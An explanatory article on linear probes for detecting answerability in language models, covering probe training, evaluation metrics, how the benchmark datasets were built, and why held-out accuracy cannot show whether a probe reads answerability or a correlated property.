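# Linear probes for answerability: whether they read one property or its correlates

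## How a linear probe for answerability is built

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states of a language model. Training changes only the classifier and leaves the language model as it was. If the classifier then sorts new inputs correctly, the model's states contain the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have used linear probes to look for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and answerability. Answerability is whether the given text or available knowledge determines an answer to a question.

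Researchers study answerability because language models often reply fluently and confidently to questions that have no answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes to test whether the internal states of a model that does this still differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler kind of probe and turned its score into a detector. With a good detector, a developer could have the system decline or ask for more information without retraining the model.

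Whether a probe for answerability works outside the laboratory depends on which property its score follows. Unanswerable questions tend to differ from answerable ones in topic, phrasing, source, and how often the model gets them wrong. Any of these differences can help a probe separate the two groups, so separating them doesn't show which property the probe reads. A probe reads a property if its score changes when that property changes and everything else stays the same.

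### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in current models, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites every vector and mixes in information from other positions in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

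A hidden state $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that Lavi and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 hidden states. A probe normally uses one of them. The choice of position matters because in most chat models a position takes in information only from the positions before it, so the state at the third word of a question cannot depend on the fourth.

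### From labelled questions to a score

A probe is trained on a fairly small set of labelled questions. Slobodkin and colleagues fitted each probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples and kept another 200 for development. Lavi and colleagues drew 4,000 examples from each dataset, half of them unanswerable, and split them into 1,200 for training, 800 for development and 2,000 for the final test. With 800 points in several thousand dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of the points, even a random one, so only the score on questions held out of training counts as evidence. As a check, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, shuffle the labels and train again, which brings the score on held-out questions down to about chance.

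Next the researcher runs the frozen model on each prompt. In most of these experiments the prompt contains a passage and a question, but the rest of the wording varies. Lavi and colleagues add an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the passage does not contain the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues ran their probes both with and without such a hint. The hint gives the model a specific reply to use, so the model's state may encode a coming decision to decline as well as whether the passage contains the answer.

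The researcher then stores one hidden state per prompt. Kamiński and colleagues take it from the last token of the prompt, the first point at which the model has processed the whole prompt. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, does the same at three depths of the network. Lavi and colleagues consider the tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. In a prompt that uses the template, the last token is usually one of these markers, so these choices often overlap. Slobodkin and colleagues instead use the last-layer state of the first generated token, which is close to the output and so may well carry information about what the model is about to write.

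Before fitting the probe, many researchers standardise the states by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training questions alone, so that no information about the test set enters the probe. This matters most when the probe is applied to another dataset, because recomputing the numbers there would re-centre the scores and hide any shift. Kamiński and colleagues therefore freeze them together with the probe.

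Methods for choosing the layer vary. Wagner picks it on a separate part of the calibration data. Kamiński and colleagues compute cross-validated scores at all layers (they fit on four fifths of the data, score the remaining fifth, and rotate) and take the layer with the best average across datasets. Lavi and colleagues have one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template position. They add each candidate to the model's states while it runs and keep the one that most raises the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". This selected layer 16 of 32 for Llama on every dataset, and layer 26 or 27 of 48 for Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The final direction therefore depends both on labels that describe the passage and on the model's tendency to decline.

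With layer, position and weights all fixed, the researcher scores the held-out questions once.

### Two ways to find the direction

Both common methods produce a direction, a vector $w$ in the space of hidden states, and score a state $h$ by the weighted sum $w \cdot h$. They differ in how they find $w$. The label $y$ is 1 for an unanswerable question and 0 for an answerable one.

The difference of means takes the average state of the $M$ unanswerable training questions and subtracts the average state of the $N$ answerable ones:

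$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y_i=0} h_i$$

Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, and that four training questions gave the states (3, 1) and (5, 3) for the unanswerable class and (1, 2) and (1, 0) for the answerable one. The class averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so $v$ = (3, 1). To score a state, multiply it entry by entry with $v$, add up, and divide by the length of $v$, which is √10 or about 3.16. The average unanswerable state scores 4.43 and the average answerable state 1.26. A threshold halfway between them sits at 2.85. A new question with the state (1.5, 5) scores (4.5 + 5)/3.16, or about 3.00, and the probe labels it unanswerable. (Lavi and colleagues set the threshold by another rule: on the development set they look for the cut that comes closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms.)

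Logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $b$ is a constant that shifts the boundary. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights and so keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Its strength $\lambda$ is another setting to tune without looking at the test set; Kamiński and colleagues choose it by an inner round of cross-validation on the training portion.

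For the same four states, training starts with all weights at zero, so every $p$ is 0.5. The penalty has no effect at this point, and gradient descent moves $w$ in proportion to the sum of $(y_i - p_i)h_i$. This is half of (3, 1) plus half of (5, 3) minus half of (1, 2) minus half of (1, 0), which equals (3, 1), exactly the difference of means. Later steps move in other directions because points that the probe already classifies with confidence contribute little and points near the boundary dominate. With weak regularisation, the weights turn towards (1, 0), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest points on either side. If training stops at $w$ = (2, 0) and $b$ = −4, all four training questions are on the correct side. The new question (1.5, 5) now gets 3 − 4 = −1, a probability of 0.27, so the probe labels it answerable.

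Two probes can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree about a new question. This can happen even in two dimensions, and there is far more room for it in four thousand. The answerability direction found in a model therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

### AUROC, balanced accuracy and F1

Studies report results in several metrics, and a small example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a probe scores three unanswerable held-out questions at 5.7, 3.2 and 2.0, and three answerable ones at 2.5, 1.6 and 0.9.

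AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the unanswerable question has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

Balanced accuracy does need one. It is the average of two shares: how many unanswerable questions the probe gets right and how many answerable ones. At the threshold of 2.85 it catches two of three unanswerable questions and clears all three answerable ones, which gives 0.83. F1 looks at one class only, usually the unanswerable one, and combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags):

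$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

At the same threshold, precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 reduces balanced accuracy to 0.67 and F1 to 0.75, but AUROC stays at 0.89 because the probe's scores are unchanged.

F1 also depends on how common the positive class is. A probe that labels every question unanswerable has an AUROC and a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on any dataset. Its F1 would be 0.67 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.57 on MuSiQue and 0.82 on Natural Questions, given the class counts in the test sets that Slobodkin and colleagues used. More than two thirds of the Natural Questions items are unanswerable. A probe can therefore reach an F1 of 0.82 without distinguishing the two classes, whereas an AUROC of 0.82 means it tends to score unanswerable questions above answerable ones. Slobodkin and colleagues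 report F1 for the unanswerable class, Lavi and colleagues report F1 for each class and the average of the two (macro F1), and Kamiński and colleagues and Wagner use AUROC. Because the metrics differ, readers can't rank these studies by their headline figures.

F1 can also mislead because question-answering papers use the name for the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer. In *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 on the test set because 48.9% of the test questions are unanswerable.

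### Properties that the labels may stand for

People who say a model "knows that it doesn't know" may mean several things, some of which are facts about the question and its context that don't depend on the model.

A question may have no answer in a given passage but have one elsewhere. For example, one passage in SQuAD 2.0 mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales but does not name it, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A reader could find the name in another book.

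A question may be one that nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", which no passage would settle.

A question may also rest on a false presupposition, meaning that it assumes something untrue. An example from *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants do not store current, so no direct answer is right, though an expert can easily explain what is wrong with the question. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier taxonomies would class it as unanswerable, but they argue that correcting the assumption counts as an answer.

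The remaining properties are facts about one particular model. The model may not know the answer. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had writers invent whole documents, and one question asks which event a fictional Greenleaf Cafe organises for a town's fitness initiative. The document contains the answer, but a model that has never seen it has no way to know. The model may also answer wrongly. The answer to "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba, and a model that names someone else has made an error on an answerable question. Finally, the model may decline to answer, rightly or not. The question "What county was Ye Rongguang born in?" comes with a text that says he was born in Wenzhou and, elsewhere, mentions a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. The dataset labels this question answerable. A cautious model could well abstain by replying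 "unanswerable", but that would not change the question.

Model-dependent labels have to be made separately for each model by running it. Wagner compares each generated answer with a list of accepted ones. To detect abstentions, Slobodkin and colleagues collected phrases that signal one, and Lavi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the replies. Labels about passages and premises already come with the dataset, which is one reason most probes use them.

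### How the datasets were made

SQuAD 2.0 extends the original SQuAD, in which every question about a Wikipedia paragraph has an answer in that paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions with no answer in their paragraphs. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, because otherwise simple word matching would identify the unanswerable questions. The workers also saw the original questions as a model for style. In a sample of 100 of the new questions, 20 used an antonym, 21 swapped a name, number or date, and 9 inserted or removed a negation. Another 7 were actually answerable.

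These precautions remove the crudest cues but leave some others. The two classes come from two rounds of writing under different instructions, and writers who want an impossible question tend to use words such as "never". A question's topic can also help predict its label in the training portion, because only 285 of the 442 articles there have any unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed articles without unanswerable questions from the development and test portions.

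*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains real queries to the Google search engine. An annotator sees a query with one Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marks a long answer (typically a paragraph) and a short one, or records that the page has none. Slobodkin and colleagues adapted the dataset into a task about single passages. Their answerable items pair a query with its long answer. Their unanswerable items pair it with another paragraph from the same article, the one closest in meaning to the query according to Sentence-BERT, a model that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

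The swap usefully holds the article constant, but the two classes do not contain the same set of questions. The test set has 3,489 answerable and 7,719 unanswerable items, so at least 4,230 of the unanswerable ones have no answerable counterpart. The swapped paragraph may also contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues found a question about where in the body the ileum is that was labeled "unanswerable", although its passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine.

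Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the multi-step questions in *MuSiQue* by chaining simple questions from five existing datasets so that the answer to one appears inside the next. They filtered out chains in which a model could answer a step without the step before. They then made unanswerable versions by removing the paragraphs that support a step, along with any others that mention the connecting name. In their version, Slobodkin and colleagues replace each missing paragraph with a similar one. Whether a question can be answered then depends on whether the paragraphs link up. A probe might detect the missing link, or only that one paragraph fits badly with the rest.

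RepLiQA deliberately gets its unanswerable questions as a by-product of how its questions are written. Monteiro and colleagues commissioned 17,954 documents of about a thousand words each on imaginary people, places and events. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text and marked a question as unanswerable if they found none, which happened for about one in five. Since the writers weren't trying to make questions unanswerable, the tell-tale phrasing of SQuAD 2.0 should be rarer. However, the contractor did not save the summaries, so nobody can check how they influenced the questions. Because the content is invented, memory doesn't help with either answerable or unanswerable questions, at least for models from before the release. The five portions came out between June 2024 and June 2025, and later models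 may have trained on them.

Yin and colleagues' SelfAware dataset contains questions without passages. They gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three analysts independently judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27% were matters of personal preference, 25% lacked scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical, 15% asked about an imagined future, and 10% were sums with too many unknowns. They chose 2,337 answerable questions for their closeness in meaning to the unanswerable ones, taking 1,487 from SQuAD, 182 from HotpotQA and 668 from TriviaQA, which are all collections of factual questions. Matching on meaning does not remove the difference in kind between quiz questions and speculation, so the label, as Kamiński and colleagues put it, coincides with the source genre.

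CREPE avoids this by taking all its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so both classes are ordinary questions from people who wanted to know something. Yu and colleagues showed annotators each question with its most upvoted comment and asked whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition in the question. Two people judged each item and a third broke ties. Of the 8,466 labelled questions, 26% had a false presupposition. The training questions date from before 2019, the development questions from the first half of 2019 and the test questions from the second half. The drawback is a vaguer label. Yu and colleagues concede that whether a question presupposes something is inherently debatable, and a question would be labelled as having no false presupposition if the top commenter let one pass.

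### Properties that occur together

Answerability correlates with other properties, such as wording, even in data that nobody built as a test. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) reports that, in a sample of 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions, 20 were not questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour, and another 4 were vague. A probe that recognised badly formed queries would score better than chance on this data without tracking anything about evidence.

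Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, annotated 800 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a multilingual collection. All had the same label, but some were unanswerable only because the search step had failed to fetch the right article, others because the query was ill-defined, and others because it rested on a false premise. SQuAD 2.0 also has questions with false premises. According to one passage, the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed rainforests to spread, but the unanswerable question asks which extinction led to the rainforests' decline. A probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may be reacting to a missing answer or to a contradiction between question and passage.

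Answerability is also correlated with correctness, since only an answerable question can be answered correctly. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 42.64% of SelfAware's answerable questions, which gives little support to their view that models plausibly have the knowledge to answer them because Wikipedia covers them. The five smaller models that Wagner ran answered between 28% and 42% correctly. At 42%, his balanced sample of 300 contains 63 questions that the model gets right, 87 answerable ones that it gets wrong, and 150 unanswerable ones. A perfect detector of correct answers would reach an AUROC of 0.71 for answerability on that sample. The two labels overlap more as models improve, and they would be identical for a model that got every answerable question right.

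The prompt can make abstention correlate with the answerability label. If it tells a model to write "unanswerable" whenever the passage lacks the information needed to answer, a model that follows the instruction declines mostly on questions labeled unanswerable. A hidden state that encoded only the upcoming refusal would then predict the label well, but it would fail on the unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway, which are the ones a detector needs to catch.

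## Why accuracy cannot show which property a probe reads

Call the property that a probe should read its target, and call a different property that tends to occur with it a nuisance. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows in a few lines that accuracy cannot distinguish a probe that reads the target from one that reads a mixture of the two. Let the target $T$ and the nuisance $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

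$$s_1 = T \qquad\qquad s_2 = T + aN, \quad 0 < a < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every example with $T=1$ scores at least 1 and every example with $T=0$ scores at most $a$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1. But if $N$ changes and $T$ stays the same, only $s_2$ changes.

For an answerability probe, let $T$ be "unanswerable" and $N$ be "asks for an opinion". The two often go together, but they are separate properties. "Which recording does the critic prefer?" asks for an opinion, and a passage that quotes the critic's review answers it. The question about the 1937 whaling treaty asks for a plain fact, and its passage does not contain it. With $a = 0.8$ the scores are:

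| Question | $T$ | $N$ | $s_1 = T$ | $s_2 = T + 0.8N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, passage has the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion, passage has the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Factual, passage lacks the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opinion, passage lacks the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 0.9, either score classifies all four kinds of question correctly, so accuracy and F1 are perfect as well. A larger test set wouldn't help tell the scores apart, since both rank the questions perfectly whatever the mix of the four kinds. But rewriting a factual question as a request for an opinion, without changing its answerability, raises $s_2$ by 0.8.

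### How correlated training data produces a mixed score

Nobody sets out to build $s_2$, but ordinary training on correlated data produces it. Suppose that a hidden state is

$$h = T\,u + N\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Half of the training questions are unanswerable, and in each class $N$ agrees with $T$ for a share $r$ of the questions. The average unanswerable state is then $u + r\,v$ and the average answerable state is $(1-r)\,v$, so the difference of means is

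$$u + (2r-1)\,v$$

At $r = 0.9$ this is $u + 0.8v$. A change in $T$ moves the score by 1 and a change in $N$ moves it by 0.8. Apart from the noise, the score is $s_2$ from the table.

The coefficient $2r-1$ is the gap between the two classes in how often the nuisance occurs, and the formula also holds with this gap as the coefficient when the two rates don't sum to 1. In SelfAware, 27% of the sampled unanswerable questions were matters of personal preference. If none of the answerable quiz questions asks for a preference, the coefficient for "asks for a preference" is 0.27. If one direction instead marked all questions that call for opinion or speculation, which is everything in that sample except the unsolvable sums, the coefficient would be 0.9.

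The difference of means ignores how widely the states scatter within each class. Linear discriminant analysis takes this into account: it multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which reduces the weight on directions where members of the same class vary a lot. In this model they vary by $s^2$ in every direction, and by a further $r(1-r)$ along $v$ because $N$ differs between members of a class. The resulting direction is proportional to

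$$u + \frac{(2r-1)\,s^2}{s^2 + r(1-r)}\,v$$

At $r = 0.9$, the weight on $v$ is 0.08 if $s^2 = 0.01$ and 0.73 if $s^2 = 1$. With little noise, $u$ alone separates the classes and the nuisance only adds scatter. With a lot of noise, the nuisance also helps separate them, and the method weights it almost as heavily as the difference of means does.

The same model gives the AUROC of each probe, both on data like the training data and on data where the correlation is different:

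| Noise variance | Probe | Weight on $N$ | AUROC, $N$ agrees with $T$ in 90% | AUROC, 50% | AUROC, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | reads $T$ only | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | difference of means | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1 | reads $T$ only | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

In the low-noise case, the two probes differ by 0.001 in AUROC, which no ordinary test set would detect, but by 0.8 in how strongly their scores follow the nuisance. In the high-noise case, the mixed probe is more accurate, so a researcher who picks the best AUROC on held-out data will choose it. That choice is fine if the only goal is to predict labels for more questions from the same source, where $N$ is evidence about $T$. But the probe becomes a poor detector when the correlation between $N$ and $T$ weakens, and its AUROC of 0.81 does not show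 that it reads answerability.

Klein ran a similar simulation with 256-dimensional states and noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. At 90% agreement, changing $N$ shifted the scores by about 0.75 times the gap between the target classes, and at 50% agreement the shift was close to zero. This held for the difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares (a method that builds its direction from the components of the data that vary most with the label).

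A probe can have a high AUROC even if the states do not contain the target. If $h$ were only $N\,v$, a probe trained on the labels for $T$ would read $N$, and its AUROC for $T$ would be exactly $r$. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.9 on an answerability dataset when the hidden states encode nothing about whether the passage has the answer, provided that some other property matches the labels in 90% of examples.

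### Balanced data and overlapping directions

Researchers can remedy this by balancing the training data so that opinion questions are equally common in both classes. Then $r = 0.5$, so the coefficient $2r-1$ is zero and the nuisance disappears from both formulas. They have to know about the nuisance and label it, but they do not need access to the model's internals.

Balancing fully removes the nuisance's effect on the score only if $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. Let $c$ be their cosine, which is $u \cdot v$ for vectors of length 1. The difference of means on balanced data is still $u$, but a change in $N$ moves the state along $v$, which changes the score by $u \cdot v = c$. With a cosine of 0.7, the nuisance moves the score 0.7 times as far as the target does, even though the two are uncorrelated in the training data. If they are also correlated, with $r = 0.9$, a change in $N$ moves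 the score by 1.50 and a change in $T$ moves it by 1.56.

Discriminant analysis partly corrects for the overlap. On balanced data the ratio of the two effects is

$$\frac{c\,s^2}{s^2 + (1-c^2)/4}$$

which for $c = 0.7$ is 0.05 at a noise variance of 0.01 and 0.62 at a noise variance of 1.

A researcher who knows $v$ could use the direction $u - c\,v$, which is at right angles to $v$ and so doesn't respond to $N$. However, this also discards the part of the target's signal that lies along $v$. At $c = 0.7$ and a noise variance of 1, its AUROC on balanced data is 0.69, against 0.75 for $u$. A researcher choosing by accuracy would again pick the probe that responds to the nuisance. In Klein's simulation with balanced training data, sensitivity to the nuisance rose by 0.83 to 0.87 between the smallest and the largest overlap, while AUROC for the same methods changed by at most 0.03.

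Overlaps of this size occur in language models. Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the direction for a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service and the direction for their opinion of its food. The overlap between answerability and "asks for an opinion" is unknown. The two could plausibly share a component, since a model may hedge when answering both unanswerable questions and questions that ask for an opinion.

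### Probes that use a nuisance they do not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use correlated features even when the target's own features are enough. Discriminant analysis almost ignored the nuisance in the low-noise case above because the target was easy to read, but we can't assume that every probe will do the same.

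Their lemma makes several assumptions, most of which help the probe. The hidden states are frozen and centred on zero, and their entries divide cleanly into target features, which depend on the target, and nuisance features, which do not. The target features alone separate the two classes perfectly with a flat boundary. The probe maximises its margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Finally, the nuisance features also separate the classes for the training examples nearest the boundary of the "clean" probe, which has the largest margin of any probe that uses only target features. Under these conditions, the probe with the largest margin overall always puts some weight on the nuisance features.

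The proof starts from the clean probe and turns its direction by a small angle $\theta$ towards the nuisance features. The target's contribution to each score shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, a loss of roughly $\theta^2/2$. The nuisance features contribute an amount proportional to $\sin\theta$, which is roughly $\theta$. Since $\theta$ is much larger than $\theta^2$, the nearest examples all end up farther from the boundary. The other examples started farther away, so they stay beyond the old margin even if they move slightly closer. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

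Suppose a probe is trained on four examples, each with a two-entry state. The first entry belongs to the target and the second to the nuisance, which is 1 for an opinion question and −1 for a factual one. The unanswerable examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the answerable ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Adding the two entries with equal weight gives a margin of √2, the largest possible. The maximum-margin probe therefore relies on the nuisance as much as on the target, even though the target is sufficient and each class contains one opinion question and one factual question. The difference of means is (4, 0), so a probe in that direction ignores the nuisance.

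Balancing the classes in this example protected the difference of means but not the maximum-margin probe. For cases like this one, where the target has a single feature, Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that the probe uses the nuisance only if the nuisance separates the examples nearest to the clean boundary. Adding the unanswerable example (1, −1) and the answerable example (−1, 1) would restore the clean probe. The researcher would therefore need balance among the examples close to the boundary, which are hard to identify in advance.

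How far this applies to answerability probes depends on how they are trained. Their training data is almost always separable, and Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression on separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues indefinitely. Probes in practice use regularisation and stop after a limited number of steps, so they may reach a different solution. The lemma also guarantees only that the weight on the nuisance isn't zero, so the weight could be tiny. Still, the lemma shows that even if the target's features are sufficient, we cannot conclude that the probe uses only those. This point is the basis of Kumar and colleagues' case against methods that erase a property along a probe's direction.

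They also propose a measure of the problem, the spuriousness score. It uses only the examples on which the nuisance and the target disagree, such as factual questions without an answer and opinion questions with one:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on these examples}}\,\right|$$

The researcher trains a clean probe on data in which the nuisance has a single value, such as factual questions only. If the original probe gets 60% of the disagreeing examples right and the clean one gets 80%, the score is 0.25. This score still measures accuracy, but on a subset chosen to break the correlation. Klein, who uses the AUROC on the same kind of subset, warns against treating a high value as proof. On these examples $N$ is always the opposite of $T$, so a probe that read only $-N$ would rank them perfectly.

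### What random labels can test

An older worry about probes is that they may learn a task on their own, with little help from the model's states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the sentences and the set of labels but assigns each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word occurs. If "run" is assigned the adjective label, every "run" in the training and test sentences counts as an adjective. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

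A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point lead on the real labels may come from its ability to memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

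Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. Word identity is a real feature of the text and a nuisance in the sense above. The control task can detect reliance on it because the random labels are assigned to words, but it would not detect reliance on a feature such as a word's position in the sentence.

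In answerability datasets, each question usually occurs only once, so memorising its random label does not help on held-out questions. This is why the shuffled labels of Kamiński and colleagues gave scores near chance. Their check shows that the procedure does not produce high scores from arbitrary labels, but it does not show which feature of the questions the probe reads, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both $T$ and $N$. The control AUROC is 0.5 for both $s_1$ and $s_2$, and subtracting it from 1 gives each a selectivity of 0.5. A probe that read only $N$, from states that contained nothing else, would still have a selectivity of 0.4 at $r = 0.9$.

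*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, for example, adopts the stronger reading and takes high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". The example of the probe that reads only $N$ shows why this does not follow.

More careful controls are possible. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching inserts a stored hidden state into a model's computation. Success depends on where in the chain the state comes from, so a probe could score well just by reading position. One of the control tasks shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. The shuffled labels still reflect how often each position succeeds, so a control probe can learn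 only those rates. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

The equivalent for answerability would shuffle the labels separately among opinion questions and among factual ones. At $r = 0.9$, a control probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.9 by reading the nuisance $N$. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach 1, beating it by 0.1. This control would detect a probe that reads only $N$, but it would not distinguish the pure score from the mixed one.

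Selectivity also may not measure memorisation properly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe with 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggests the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the model's states can't contain random labels, so any success on the control task must come from the probe. But states that make words easy to tell apart also make it easy to attach an arbitrary label to each word.

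Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, considers the related problem of using probes to detect whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data. Such a probe compares two sets of items and will use anything that separates them. Braun therefore requires a second control alongside the random labels: the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the sets.

### Description length and mutual information

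Two papers from 2020 replace accuracy with quantities from information theory. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels directly, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat these steps until all the labels are sent. A label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probe gave it 0.9. The total is small if the probe learns to predict the labels from few examples.

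Description length separates real from random labels much more sharply than accuracy does. On the first layer of ELMo, a network with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's random labels, with code lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. But a correlated nuisance is also a real regularity, and a probe can learn it quickly. In the model above with a noise variance of 1, $N$ improves the probe's predictions and so shortens the code. Description length would therefore rank the mixed probe higher, for the same reason that AUROC does.

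Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which the states $R$ reduce the uncertainty about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the states, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Under this definition, a more powerful probe is always preferable because it gives a better estimate, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation.

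Pimentel and colleagues then show that the definition makes the original question nearly trivial. If no two inputs produce the same vectors, which is nearly certain with continuous numbers, one could in principle recover the text from the hidden states. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about any property of the text as the text does. If the passage and the question together determine the answerability label, the hidden states do too, even in a model with random weights. Researchers usually want to know how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues say that they have no satisfactory measure of this.

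They propose putting a probe's result in context by measuring the gain, which is the information in the full states minus the information in a deliberately reduced version of them. For part-of-speech labels, they compared the states of BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In the others it was zero or slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. The error arises because the two probes do not fit their data equally well, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that it is small only when they fit about equally well.

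With the nuisance as the reduced version, the gain measures how much the states reveal about answerability beyond whether the question asks for an opinion. This is a sensible measure of the states, but it does not distinguish the two scores. When half of the questions are unanswerable, $T$ carries one bit, of which $N$ supplies 0.53 bits at $r = 0.9$. The gain is the remaining 0.47 bits for both $s_1$ and $s_2$, because one can recover $T$ perfectly from either. Mutual information measures whether the target is recoverable from a score, and it does not fall when the score also varies with something else.

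### Convergent and discriminant evidence

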